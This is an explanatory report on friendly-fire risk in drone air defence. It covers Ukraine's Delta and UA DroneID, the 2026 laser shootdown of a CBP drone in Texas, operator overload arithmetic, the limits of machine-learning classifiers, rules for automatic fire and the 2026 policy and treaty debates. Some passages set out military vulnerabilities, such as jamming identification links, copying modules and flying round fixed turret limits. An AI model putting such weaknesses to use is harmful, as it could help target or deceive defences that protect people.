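The simplest remedy is for drone operators to message nearby units and agree on a time and direction for a safe flight, as they sometimes do. This costs nothing and needs no equipment on the drone. But a soldier deciding whether to bring down a drone must have received the message, remember it and believe that it describes the drone overhead. If the plan changes, or a jammed drone returns by another route, the message becomes useless or misleading.

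Delta, Ukraine's online battle-management system, gives units a common map on a phone or tablet. The map has a layer for Ukrainian drones, which UNIAN says may reduce friendly fire. The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that Delta links every drone, sensor and strike weapon in a single network, according to *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (Легалов and Барышников, 2026), but this claim goes further than the Ukrainian evidence supports.

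Delta identifies friendly drones through UA DroneID, which Aerorozvidka developed with the security company Cossack Labs and two Ukrainian ministries. Ordinary IFF responds only when queried, but with UA DroneID a friendly drone's position and mission data go to Delta in real time. Anyone looking at Delta's map can then see that the drone is Ukrainian without using an interrogator to send it a signal.

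That person may not be looking at one. According to Cossack Labs' *What is UA DroneID?*, the information is meant for duty officers in coordination centres, drone crews and the services that manage uncrewed systems. These people can warn a jamming team or call off an interceptor. An infantryman who hears a drone 50 metres away has no time to check a map and good reason not to light up a screen at night.

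Jamming can disrupt this remedy too. If friendly jammers cover the link that carries the drone's reports, the reports will stop just as the drone loses control and starts to behave strangely. The drone would vanish from the friendly layer and could reappear on radar as an unknown. A map that kept its last position and showed "friendly drone, contact lost" would be more useful than one that removed it. Nobody has said whether the Switchblade carried UA DroneID.

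The developers say the system reached the front in 2023 and cut friendly-fire cases by about 90 per cent. If friendly action had caused 50 of every 100 losses and other losses stayed the same, that cut would leave five friendly cases among 55 losses, or about 9 per cent. This hardly fits Rozhkov's statement, made when Delta already had its drone layer, that friendly fire and jamming are among the main causes of loss.

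Both could be right if the 90 per cent applies only to units or drones that use the system. When the developers presented it at a 2025 exhibition, more than 15 manufacturers had integrated it and dozens more were joining, but Ukraine's drone makers range from large firms to people in garages. In 2026 Beskrestnov was still warning that such incidents would multiply without reliable identification. The developers have published no counts of drones flown or lost, and no outsider appears to have checked their figure, so it is encouraging but not enough to judge how well the system works across the front.

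Physical protection of the modules against capture was still among the project's next steps in 2025. Cossack Labs had listed device security, alongside cryptography, as part of its job when it joined. If Russian forces could copy a working module, they might make one of their drones appear friendly on the map, and Ukrainian troops who trusted the map would let it through.

The American company uAvionix tries to avoid this by keeping military codes off the drone. Its *Secure IFF for sUAS* describes a tracker of about 28 grams, with its own battery and GPS, that reports the drone's position over a commercially encrypted link. A hub checks that the tracker is on an approved list and rebroadcasts the position in Mode 5. An enemy who captures the tracker gets no Mode 5 key, and the owners can remove the tracker from the list. But if the hub fails or loses contact, every drone that relies on it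 loses its Mode 5 identification at once. This is the vendor's description of its own product, and it includes no combat results.

### A laser in Texas

A missing message can lead to friendly fire even in peacetime. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that US officials confirmed the owner, and identifies the weapon as a LOCUST laser.

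In a joint statement, the Defense Department, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged an engagement with a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. They did not say who owned the drone or what weapon was used, as Slayton (2026) pointed out in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*. Reports disagree about the day of the shootdown, but this does not cast doubt on the event. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* and Altman and Newdick put it on Wednesday 25 February, while Funk and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Our heads are exploding*, put it on Thursday. The FAA closed more airspace and Congress learned of the shootdown on Thursday, which may explain the later date.

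The cause seems to have been poor coordination. CBP had not told the Pentagon its drone would be in the area, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Laser Downs Customs Border Patrol Drone in Texas* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the Defense Department had not realised who was flying the drone. About two weeks earlier, CBP personnel had fired a laser borrowed from the Army at an object near El Paso that reportedly turned out to be a party balloon.

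The sky there was far less crowded than Ukraine's. Officials told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. That is about 150 a day, or one every ten minutes along the whole border. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the laser crew was overloaded, and a call to CBP might have prevented the mistake.

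Three Democratic members of Congress blamed the White House for bypassing a bill to train counter-drone operators and improve communication between the agencies, according to *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026). The agencies promised closer cooperation. The military has kept using the laser, and by early September 2026 it had used it to disable three more drones along the Texas border, according to *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

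### Sixty drones and one operator

Ukrainian defenders often face far more drones at once. OSW, a Polish research institute, cites Ukrainian figures of 1,399 Russian drones and 63 missiles between the evening of 3 February and the morning of 10 February 2026. That averages about nine drones an hour across a very large country, but attackers concentrate them because a defence that can cope with nine an hour may fail against 60 in ten minutes.

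If one drone arrives every ten seconds and a single operator needs 20 seconds to check each one, then after ten minutes 30 of the 60 drones will still be unchecked.

Many of those 30 are already out of time. Suppose the radar first picks up each drone 12 kilometres away and it flies at 180 kilometres an hour. It arrives in four minutes, so the defence has at most four minutes to identify it and fire. The operator checks the drones in order, starting with one that appears at time zero. He finishes with drone *n* after 20*n* seconds, and that drone appeared after 10(*n* − 1) seconds. The time between its appearance and the end of its check is therefore

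20*n* − 10(*n* − 1) = 10*n* + 10 seconds.

The operator would finish checking the 23rd drone exactly four minutes after it appears, which is the whole window. The 24th appears 3 minutes and 50 seconds into the attack, and its check would end ten seconds after it had hit its target. If the operator keeps working in order, he is too late for that drone and all 36 that follow. If he skips drones that he can no longer reach in time, he still fails to check 19 of the 60. In practice he would do worse, because an interceptor needs part of the four minutes to fly to the drone.

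Small changes in the workload have large effects:

| Case | Drones to check | Time between arrivals | When drones begin to run out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 10 seconds | 3 min 50 s |
| The attacker adds 20 decoys | 80 | 7.5 seconds | 2 min 15 s |
| 20 of the 60 are friends that identify themselves | 40 | 15 seconds | Never |
| Each check takes 10 seconds | 60 | 10 seconds | Never |

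*Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes the Gerbera, a cheap decoy that looks like the Geran-2 attack drones Russia sends with it. A crew that cannot tell the two apart has to spend as much time on a decoy as on an attack drone.

The third row of the table shows the strongest argument for systems such as UA DroneID. Even if they cover only some drones, they can save others by reducing the operator's workload. In this example, automatically identifying a third of the drones gives him time to check each of the others before it arrives, though with as little as 25 seconds to spare. If jamming cuts contact with the friendly drones, they go back into his queue.

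Shorter checks would help too. *Contingency Clarification Protocols for Reliable Counter-Drone Operation* (2023) reports a simulation in which resolving a doubtful identification took a few seconds. The delay mattered only when a defence had to act immediately. That work concerned illegal drones, however, and jammers along a front line may block even a quick exchange of messages.

An overloaded operator can also save time by dismissing a track. A misjudgement of this kind seems to have led to the deaths at Tower 22 in Jordan in January 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), the final analysis contradicted both early accounts and found that the defenders had detected the drone long before it struck but dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash" without investigating. Nothing suggests that the base was saturated. But the more false returns a radar produces, the more often operators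 will be right to dismiss a track, and the easier it becomes to dismiss one without checking.

### Crewed aircraft among the drones

Both sides in Ukraine still fly jets and helicopters through this airspace. Both have lost some in circumstances that suggest friendly fire, though the public evidence is rarely good.

In October 2025 Russia lost a Su-30SM fighter over Crimea while its air defences were fighting off a Ukrainian drone attack. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Shot Down Its Own Fighter Jet Over Crimea During Drone Attack* (2025), the Ukrainian Navy said the Russians had shot it down themselves, citing intercepted radio messages about both engines catching fire and the crew ejecting. Pro-war Russian Telegram channels confirmed the loss and the ejection but said the cause was unknown, and the Russian authorities did not comment. The loss is therefore well supported, but the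 claim of friendly fire comes from an enemy with an interest in embarrassing Russia, and an engine fire could have other causes.

Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot in August 2024 during a mass Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a Ukrainian member of parliament and prominent critic of the military command, said a Ukrainian Patriot battery had shot it down. Early accounts also considered pilot error and mechanical failure. Her allegation is plausible given Patriot's history of friendly fire, but it does not establish the cause.

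An aircraft lost among drones may have been shot down by one of them. OSW also notes the loss of a Ukrainian Mi-24 helicopter in February 2026. Some sources said it was hit by an anti-aircraft missile fired from a Shahed, the type of attack drone that helicopters hunt. If drones can fire at the aircraft chasing them, friendly fire is no longer the obvious explanation when a pilot disappears during a chase.

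These cases are too uncertain to yield an error rate, but invented numbers can show how the danger differs from that of 2003. Suppose 200 enemy drones attack while 20 friendly aircraft are in the air. The defence engages every drone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it also fires at any given friendly aircraft. The formula used for Iraq then gives:

| | Iraq, 2003 | Mass drone attack (invented) |
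|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 20 |
| Enemy targets engaged | 9 | 200 |
| Chance that a friendly flight comes under fire | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected friends hit | 2 | 0.2 |
| Friendly share of shots | 18% | 0.1% |

In the last row, only about one shot in 1,000 in the drone attack is aimed at a friend. That share is so low because the enemy drones add so many correct shots to the total. Each friendly flight is still about 200 times more likely to be hit than in Iraq, where pilots already feared Patriot. With one such attack every night, the defence would shoot down about one friendly aircraft every five nights, or six a month.

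A commander who judges a battery by the share of its shots that hit the enemy could therefore miss a serious danger to his own pilots. To measure that danger, he would also have to count friendly flights, including those that landed safely. On the night the Su-30SM was lost, Russia claimed to have destroyed 61 drones. If Russian fire did bring down the jet, it was one of that night's 62 kills. Nobody outside Russia can work out the risk to a Russian pilot from that figure without knowing how many other jets flew through the same defences. One night with a known loss would not be a fair sample either.

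With twenty crewed aircraft, one person can keep a list of who has taken off and who has landed. The list costs almost nothing and does not depend on a transponder, but it has to reach the people who fire. No one person could keep such a list for all the drones over a mile of front.

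## How much firing to leave to machines: the dispute in 2025 and 2026

Since nobody can keep a list of every drone over a front line, armed forces are leaving more of the identification, and some of the firing, to software trained to recognise drones. Programmers wrote the criteria that Patriot used in 2003 to identify anti-radiation missiles by hand, so the RAF board could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. A machine-learning classifier derives its criteria from labelled examples, such as images, radar echoes or radio signals. Nobody can read those criteria in the same way, so developers have to test how broad they are.

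The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of them, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects on operations. Finding risks may be a sign that a team looked harder for them.

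### What the machine decides and what a person approves

Computerised rifle sights leave most of the decision to the soldier. The British Army ordered 225 SMASH sights from the Israeli company Smart Shooter in 2023. The soldier alone judges who a drone belongs to, chooses the target and squeezes the trigger. The sight tracks the drone and releases the shot when it calculates that the bullet will hit.

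With an interceptor drone, a person may approve the launch without seeing what the interceptor finally hits. Poland and Romania began deploying Merops, an American interceptor system, in November 2025. The Associated Press reported then that it uses AI to navigate when jamming cuts its satellite and radio links. A crew decides to launch, but if the link fails, nobody can check what the interceptor has found. If its camera had a ten-degree field of view, it would cover a strip of sky about 175 metres wide at one kilometre. If the intended target has turned away, the interceptor may instead attack a friendly drone in that strip, though the crew approved an attack on a different track. In Hawley's later account, Nathan White died in much the same way, when a Patriot missile searched for a target that did not exist and found his jet.

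Gun turrets can leave more of the firing to the machine. In 2025 UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that it said could find, track and shoot at drones with almost no human involvement. On that description, a person decides only where to put the turret and when to switch it on. UNITED24 said a prototype had shot down four Shaheds, but it was also raising money to build more turrets.

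Command software may influence every shot even if it does not fire the weapons. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced what its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called a network of AI agents for commanders, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". The software gathers and arranges the information, and a person chooses the target. How independently that person can choose depends on whether they can see information the software has not already sorted.

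### A type is not an owner

Even a classifier that identified every drone model correctly would not show which side was flying the drone. The Russian and Ukrainian armies fly the same Chinese quadcopters, such as the Mavic. If 60 of the 100 Mavics over a sector are Ukrainian, a Ukrainian gunner who correctly identifies a Mavic knows only that it is 60 per cent likely to be on his side. The Shahed used to be easier to attribute, but in December 2025 US Central Command announced that it had a squadron of LUCAS attack drones, whose design is based on the Shahed, in the Middle East. American crews there can no longer treat that shape as proof that a drone is hostile.

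A classifier also meets aircraft that were not in its training data. Many classifiers give each type they know a score, *z*, and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of type *i* = e^(*z* of type *i*) / sum of e^*z* over all known types

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise only Shaheds, Mavics and birds. A clear picture of a Shahed gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, which the softmax formula converts to 94 per cent for "Shahed". A new friendly drone that resembles none of the three might get −6, −9 and −10. These scores are much lower, but the gaps between them are the same, so the result is again 94 per cent for "Shahed". The crew can therefore see a high percentage for the best-fitting known type even when none fits well.

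Engineers can set a minimum score below which the classifier reports "unknown". That is safer, but it sends every new drone model to a person until the developers notice the model and retrain the software. Three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

In published tests, drone detection systems make more errors when they have to identify more about the drone. Al-Sa'd and colleagues (2019), in *RF-based drone detection and identification using deep learning approaches*, recorded the radio signals of three commercial drones and published the recordings as the DroneRF dataset. Their neural network was wrong 0.3 per cent of the time about whether a drone was present, 15.5 per cent of the time when it also had to name the type, and 53.2 per cent of the time when it had to give both the type and what the drone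 was doing, such as hovering or flying. They did not test whether the network could identify who owned the drone.

In *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments*, Glüge and colleagues (2024) tested their classifiers on their own dataset of noisy radio signals and in the field. On the dataset, the models averaged at least 85 per cent accuracy as long as the noise was less than about 16 times as strong as the signal. In the field test, they averaged just above 80 per cent, and accuracy varied with how far away the transmitter was and where the antenna pointed.

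These are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class, so they can be high even when a classifier does very badly on one class. If it gets six classes right 90 per cent of the time and a seventh only 20 per cent of the time, its balanced accuracy is 80 per cent. A commander would want to know whether the seventh was one of his own drones. Radio classifiers also cannot identify a drone that sends no radio signal, such as one controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

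Averages over time mislead in the same way. A camera system that is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air and 79 per cent of the time in smoke or darkness will score 98 per cent if one test in 20 takes place in bad conditions. In an attack at night or through smoke, it will be wrong 21 per cent of the time.

Testing cannot easily rule out rare mistakes either. When a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. To keep friendly aircraft to 1 per cent of its engagements in Iraq, Patriot would have needed an error rate of one in 450,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 1.35 million trials without an error. Because the trials must be independent, a thousand video frames of the same drone on the same afternoon are much closer to one trial than to a thousand.

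### When people are too slow

The Pentagon officially backed the argument for more automatic fire in April 2026, when it approved a new doctrine on how American forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, and NDTV carried its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This passage is about future targeting in general, so it does not order forces to put air defences on automatic.

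The argument for letting a gun fire without human approval is strongest in the last seconds of a drone attack. If six drones approach a power station together at 180 kilometres an hour, a gun there with a range of 1.5 kilometres has 30 seconds to stop them. If the gun needs four seconds for each drone and its operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, it can stop three before the rest arrive. Without the approvals, it can stop all six in 24 seconds. If no crewed aircraft is nearby, a mistaken shot would destroy only a friendly drone, whereas a Shahed that gets through may kill people and cut off a city's electricity.

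People also have a poor record of identifying aircraft, as Vincennes, Gettysburg and, if the press accounts are right, the F-15Es over Kuwait show. A turret will not jam every frequency in a panic, as infantry sometimes do.

But sometimes there are too few operators. In the earlier example, two operators would have kept up with the 60 drones that overwhelmed one. Adding staff helps less against a ballistic missile, because a second operator does not shorten the first one's check.

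Machines also repeat their mistakes more consistently than people do. If a software update makes one type of friendly drone look hostile, every turret with that update may fire at every drone of that type. Fifty human gunners would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same one at the same time. The Pentagon's doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

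### Asking a person when a pilot might be there

After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force required one of its controllers to approve every shot. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, has pursued a broader version of this idea in Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that he added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. The provision is not specific to air defence. In that setting, such a requirement matters most for tracks that may have a crew, because a quadcopter has nobody aboard.

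Requiring human approval only for those tracks could take very little time. In an hour-long raid by 200 drones, with 20 friendly crewed aircraft also flying, the radar might measure one drone in 20 as large or fast enough to be a crewed aircraft. The operator would then have ten drones and 20 friendly aircraft to check, which would take ten minutes at 20 seconds each. The guns could fire on the other 190 drones automatically, and the operator would have time to ring an air base about a doubtful track.

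This depends on the system sending the right tracks to the operator. A rule requiring approval only for crewed aircraft would not have protected the Tornado in 2003, because Patriot's software had already labelled it a missile.

Sending every track above a certain speed or height to a person is safer than sorting tracks by label, because a mislabelled jet then goes to a person too. But so does every ballistic missile, which leaves the crew with the same problem that led the Army to use automatic mode in 1991. The rule therefore suits raids by slow drones much better than attacks in which drones and missiles arrive together.

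The person also needs information that the machine lacks, such as a list of friendly aircraft in flight or a line to a controller who is talking to the pilots.

### Knowing who is flying

The Defense Science Board's 2005 study of Patriot recommended more human control, but also working IFF, a shared air picture and safe return routes for friendly aircraft. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist who described the Switchblade case, warned that such losses would multiply without reliable identification. On this view, the dispute over whether a person or a machine decides to fire focuses on too late a step, because friendly aircraft have to be identified first.

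A small formula shows why the view is attractive. Let *u* be the share of friendly aircraft that a defence fails to confirm, and *s* the chance that it then fires at one of them. The risk to a friendly aircraft is

*u* × *s*.

If 40 per cent go unconfirmed (*u*) and the defence fires at 5 per cent of those (*s*), the risk is 2 per cent. Halving either number halves the risk. But a crew that lowers *s* by being more cautious with unknown aircraft will also hold fire against some enemies, while better identification lowers *u* without this drawback.

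A call to the agency that owned the drone might have prevented the laser shootdown in Texas, but a rule requiring human approval would have made little difference, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the laser fired by itself.

However, identification is slow to fix, and it fails most often when crews especially need it. The United States took about 16 years to replace Mode 4, and jamming can cut a friendly drone off from the map that is supposed to protect it. Better identification narrows the dispute over automatic fire but doesn't end it, because even if *u* falls to 10 per cent, somebody has to decide what the guns will do about the remaining tenth.

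### Limits set before the attack

A commander can allow automatic fire only under certain conditions. The table sets out five limits for an imaginary turret guarding a power station.

| Automatic fire only at | Friendly aircraft this protects | Friendly aircraft it can still endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Objects classified as drones | Crewed aircraft, if the classifier is right | Friendly drones and mislabelled jets |
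| Speeds below 250 km/h | Jets in normal flight | Helicopters, light aircraft and most drones |
| Heights below 500 metres | Aircraft passing overhead | Helicopters, and jets taking off or landing |
| Objects within 1.5 km of the station | Everyone who stays outside | A pilot with an old map, or a drone that has lost its link |
| Times between midnight and 5 a.m. | Daytime flights | A night mission or a late return |

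The five limits do not fail independently. If they did, and each failed to protect one friendly flight in ten, all five would fail together for only one flight in 100,000. But a helicopter hunting Shaheds near the station at night is slow, low, inside the zone and flying when the turret is permitted to fire. Only the classifier still protects it, and that may fail one time in ten. The crew would need to switch the turret to manual whenever a helicopter entered the zone, and they would again depend on somebody telling them it was coming.

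Enemies can exploit fixed limits. An attacker who learns that the turret ignores anything above 500 metres will fly at 600, and a cruise missile will fly faster than the limit on target speed. So somebody must be able to lift the limits during an attack. If only a distant headquarters can do it, the turret may be useless when communications fail. Letting the local crew do it avoids that problem, but a frightened crew may lift the limits on weak evidence. The crew that shot down the Tornado was using this kind of local freedom to act in self-defence.

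One compromise is to let the local commander lift a limit for a few minutes, after which the limit returns unless headquarters extends the permission. It is harder to decide what a weapon should do when it loses its link to headquarters. If it may then fire at everything, an enemy can cause friendly fire by jamming the link, but if it stops automatic fire, the same jamming weakens the defence. A turret in a small zone that friendly aircraft never enter can reasonably keep firing automatically, but a Patriot battery beneath a busy return route should probably require human approval, at least for tracks that could be aircraft.

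These limits are most useful when they are based on simple measurements. A radar can measure height or speed inaccurately, but a commander can understand and test a limit of 500 metres far more easily than the way a classifier identifies a Shahed.

### Pilots who look before they hit

Ukraine's piloted interceptor drones offer another way to keep a person involved. The pilot chases the target while watching it through a camera, which gives a closer look than a radar screen. The pilot can also break off the attack until the last moment, whereas a gunner cannot recall a bullet.

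The pilot gets only a short look, though. A thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 40-degree view has 16 pixels per degree. A Shahed's wings span about 2.5 metres, so they cover about eight pixels at 300 metres and about 23, still rather few, at 100 metres. An interceptor closing at 30 metres a second takes almost seven seconds to get from 300 metres to 100, and impact follows about three seconds later.

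This helps to explain how an interceptor crew could mistake a Switchblade for a Russian V2U. The West Point cadets in the aircraft-recognition experiment made mistakes even with no time limit. Interceptor pilots have far more experience with their targets, but they work in the dark, at speed and with a moving camera.

Pilots are also scarce. If each interception takes five minutes, a pilot can fly two in ten minutes, so a raid of 60 drones in that time would need 30 pilots within reach. Software could fly most of the chase, with the pilot only confirming the target at the end, so one pilot could handle several interceptors. That would save time, but the pilot would become a supervisor who might have to confirm two targets at once, in the last three seconds of both chases.

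The method works best where raids are small enough for the available pilots to handle and the two sides' drones look different. It needs a video link throughout the interception, so jamming can remove both the pilot's control and the human check.

### American rules after the 2023 directive

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, states that Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. A separate note from the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive's standard of "human judgment" is met if somebody assesses the situation and decides to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

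A Pentagon official gave Bloomberg a more restrictive description, saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This seems to conflict with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official did not count Patriot's older, hand-written rules as AI. The official was also describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaching the directive.

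The directive itself is due for revision. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary, whose department the administration now calls the Department of War, to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the military has adequate safeguards for using AI in strikes. No revised version seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text appears to be the current one.

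Some AI companies have tried to set their own limits. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the American company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Limits set in a supplier's contract are fragile because the Pentagon can buy from another company.

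Kelly's provision would put a requirement into law, but Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House approved its own version in July by 216 to 212 and that the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill. Negotiators were working on a compromise. Unless a final bill becomes law by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress has to start again.

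The Pentagon is trying to get counter-drone weapons to its forces faster. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Under the memo, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November.

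The memo does not change the rules on when crews may use the weapons, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. But it does affect how thoroughly the weapons are checked first. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This saves time for a gun whose parts stay the same, but a classifier can become less reliable without any change to its code if its own side buys a drone it was not trained to recognise. Whether the services can then review the classifier again depends on whether reviewers count the purchase as a material change.

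Two other parts of the memo could reduce friendly fire. It supports Project Spectrum Strike, software that coordinates the government's use of radio frequencies, which might help keep jammers away from friendly drones. It also counts the delivery of a weapon as a success only if its operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. Hawley had been asking the Army for something similar since the 1990s.

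The number of friendly drones that American batteries have to recognise is also likely to grow. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Its leaders aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Their memo also called for instructions to the services on careers in robotics. A proper career path might keep drone crews in the same work long enough to become expert.

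### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a final report containing elements for a possible international agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Two months later, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

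The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. More than 100 states had wanted a treaty, but decisions need the consent of all 128 members, so a few objections were enough to block one. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had dragged out the talks and that the United States had not supported binding rules either. The Greek site InfoCom named Israel as another opponent. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want automatic defences against drones, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol.

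Those two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A turret that fires only at drones would probably fall under the restrictions if its behaviour was predictable enough. A classifier that assigns high confidence to its labels for aircraft it wasn't trained on might not be.

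The talks are mainly about protecting civilians and others whom the law of war shields, not an army's own pilots. But the restrictions the Red Cross has proposed since 2021 include limits on what types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and on where and for how long it may operate. An air-defence commander would need much the same limits to protect friendly aircraft, and can impose them without waiting for a treaty.
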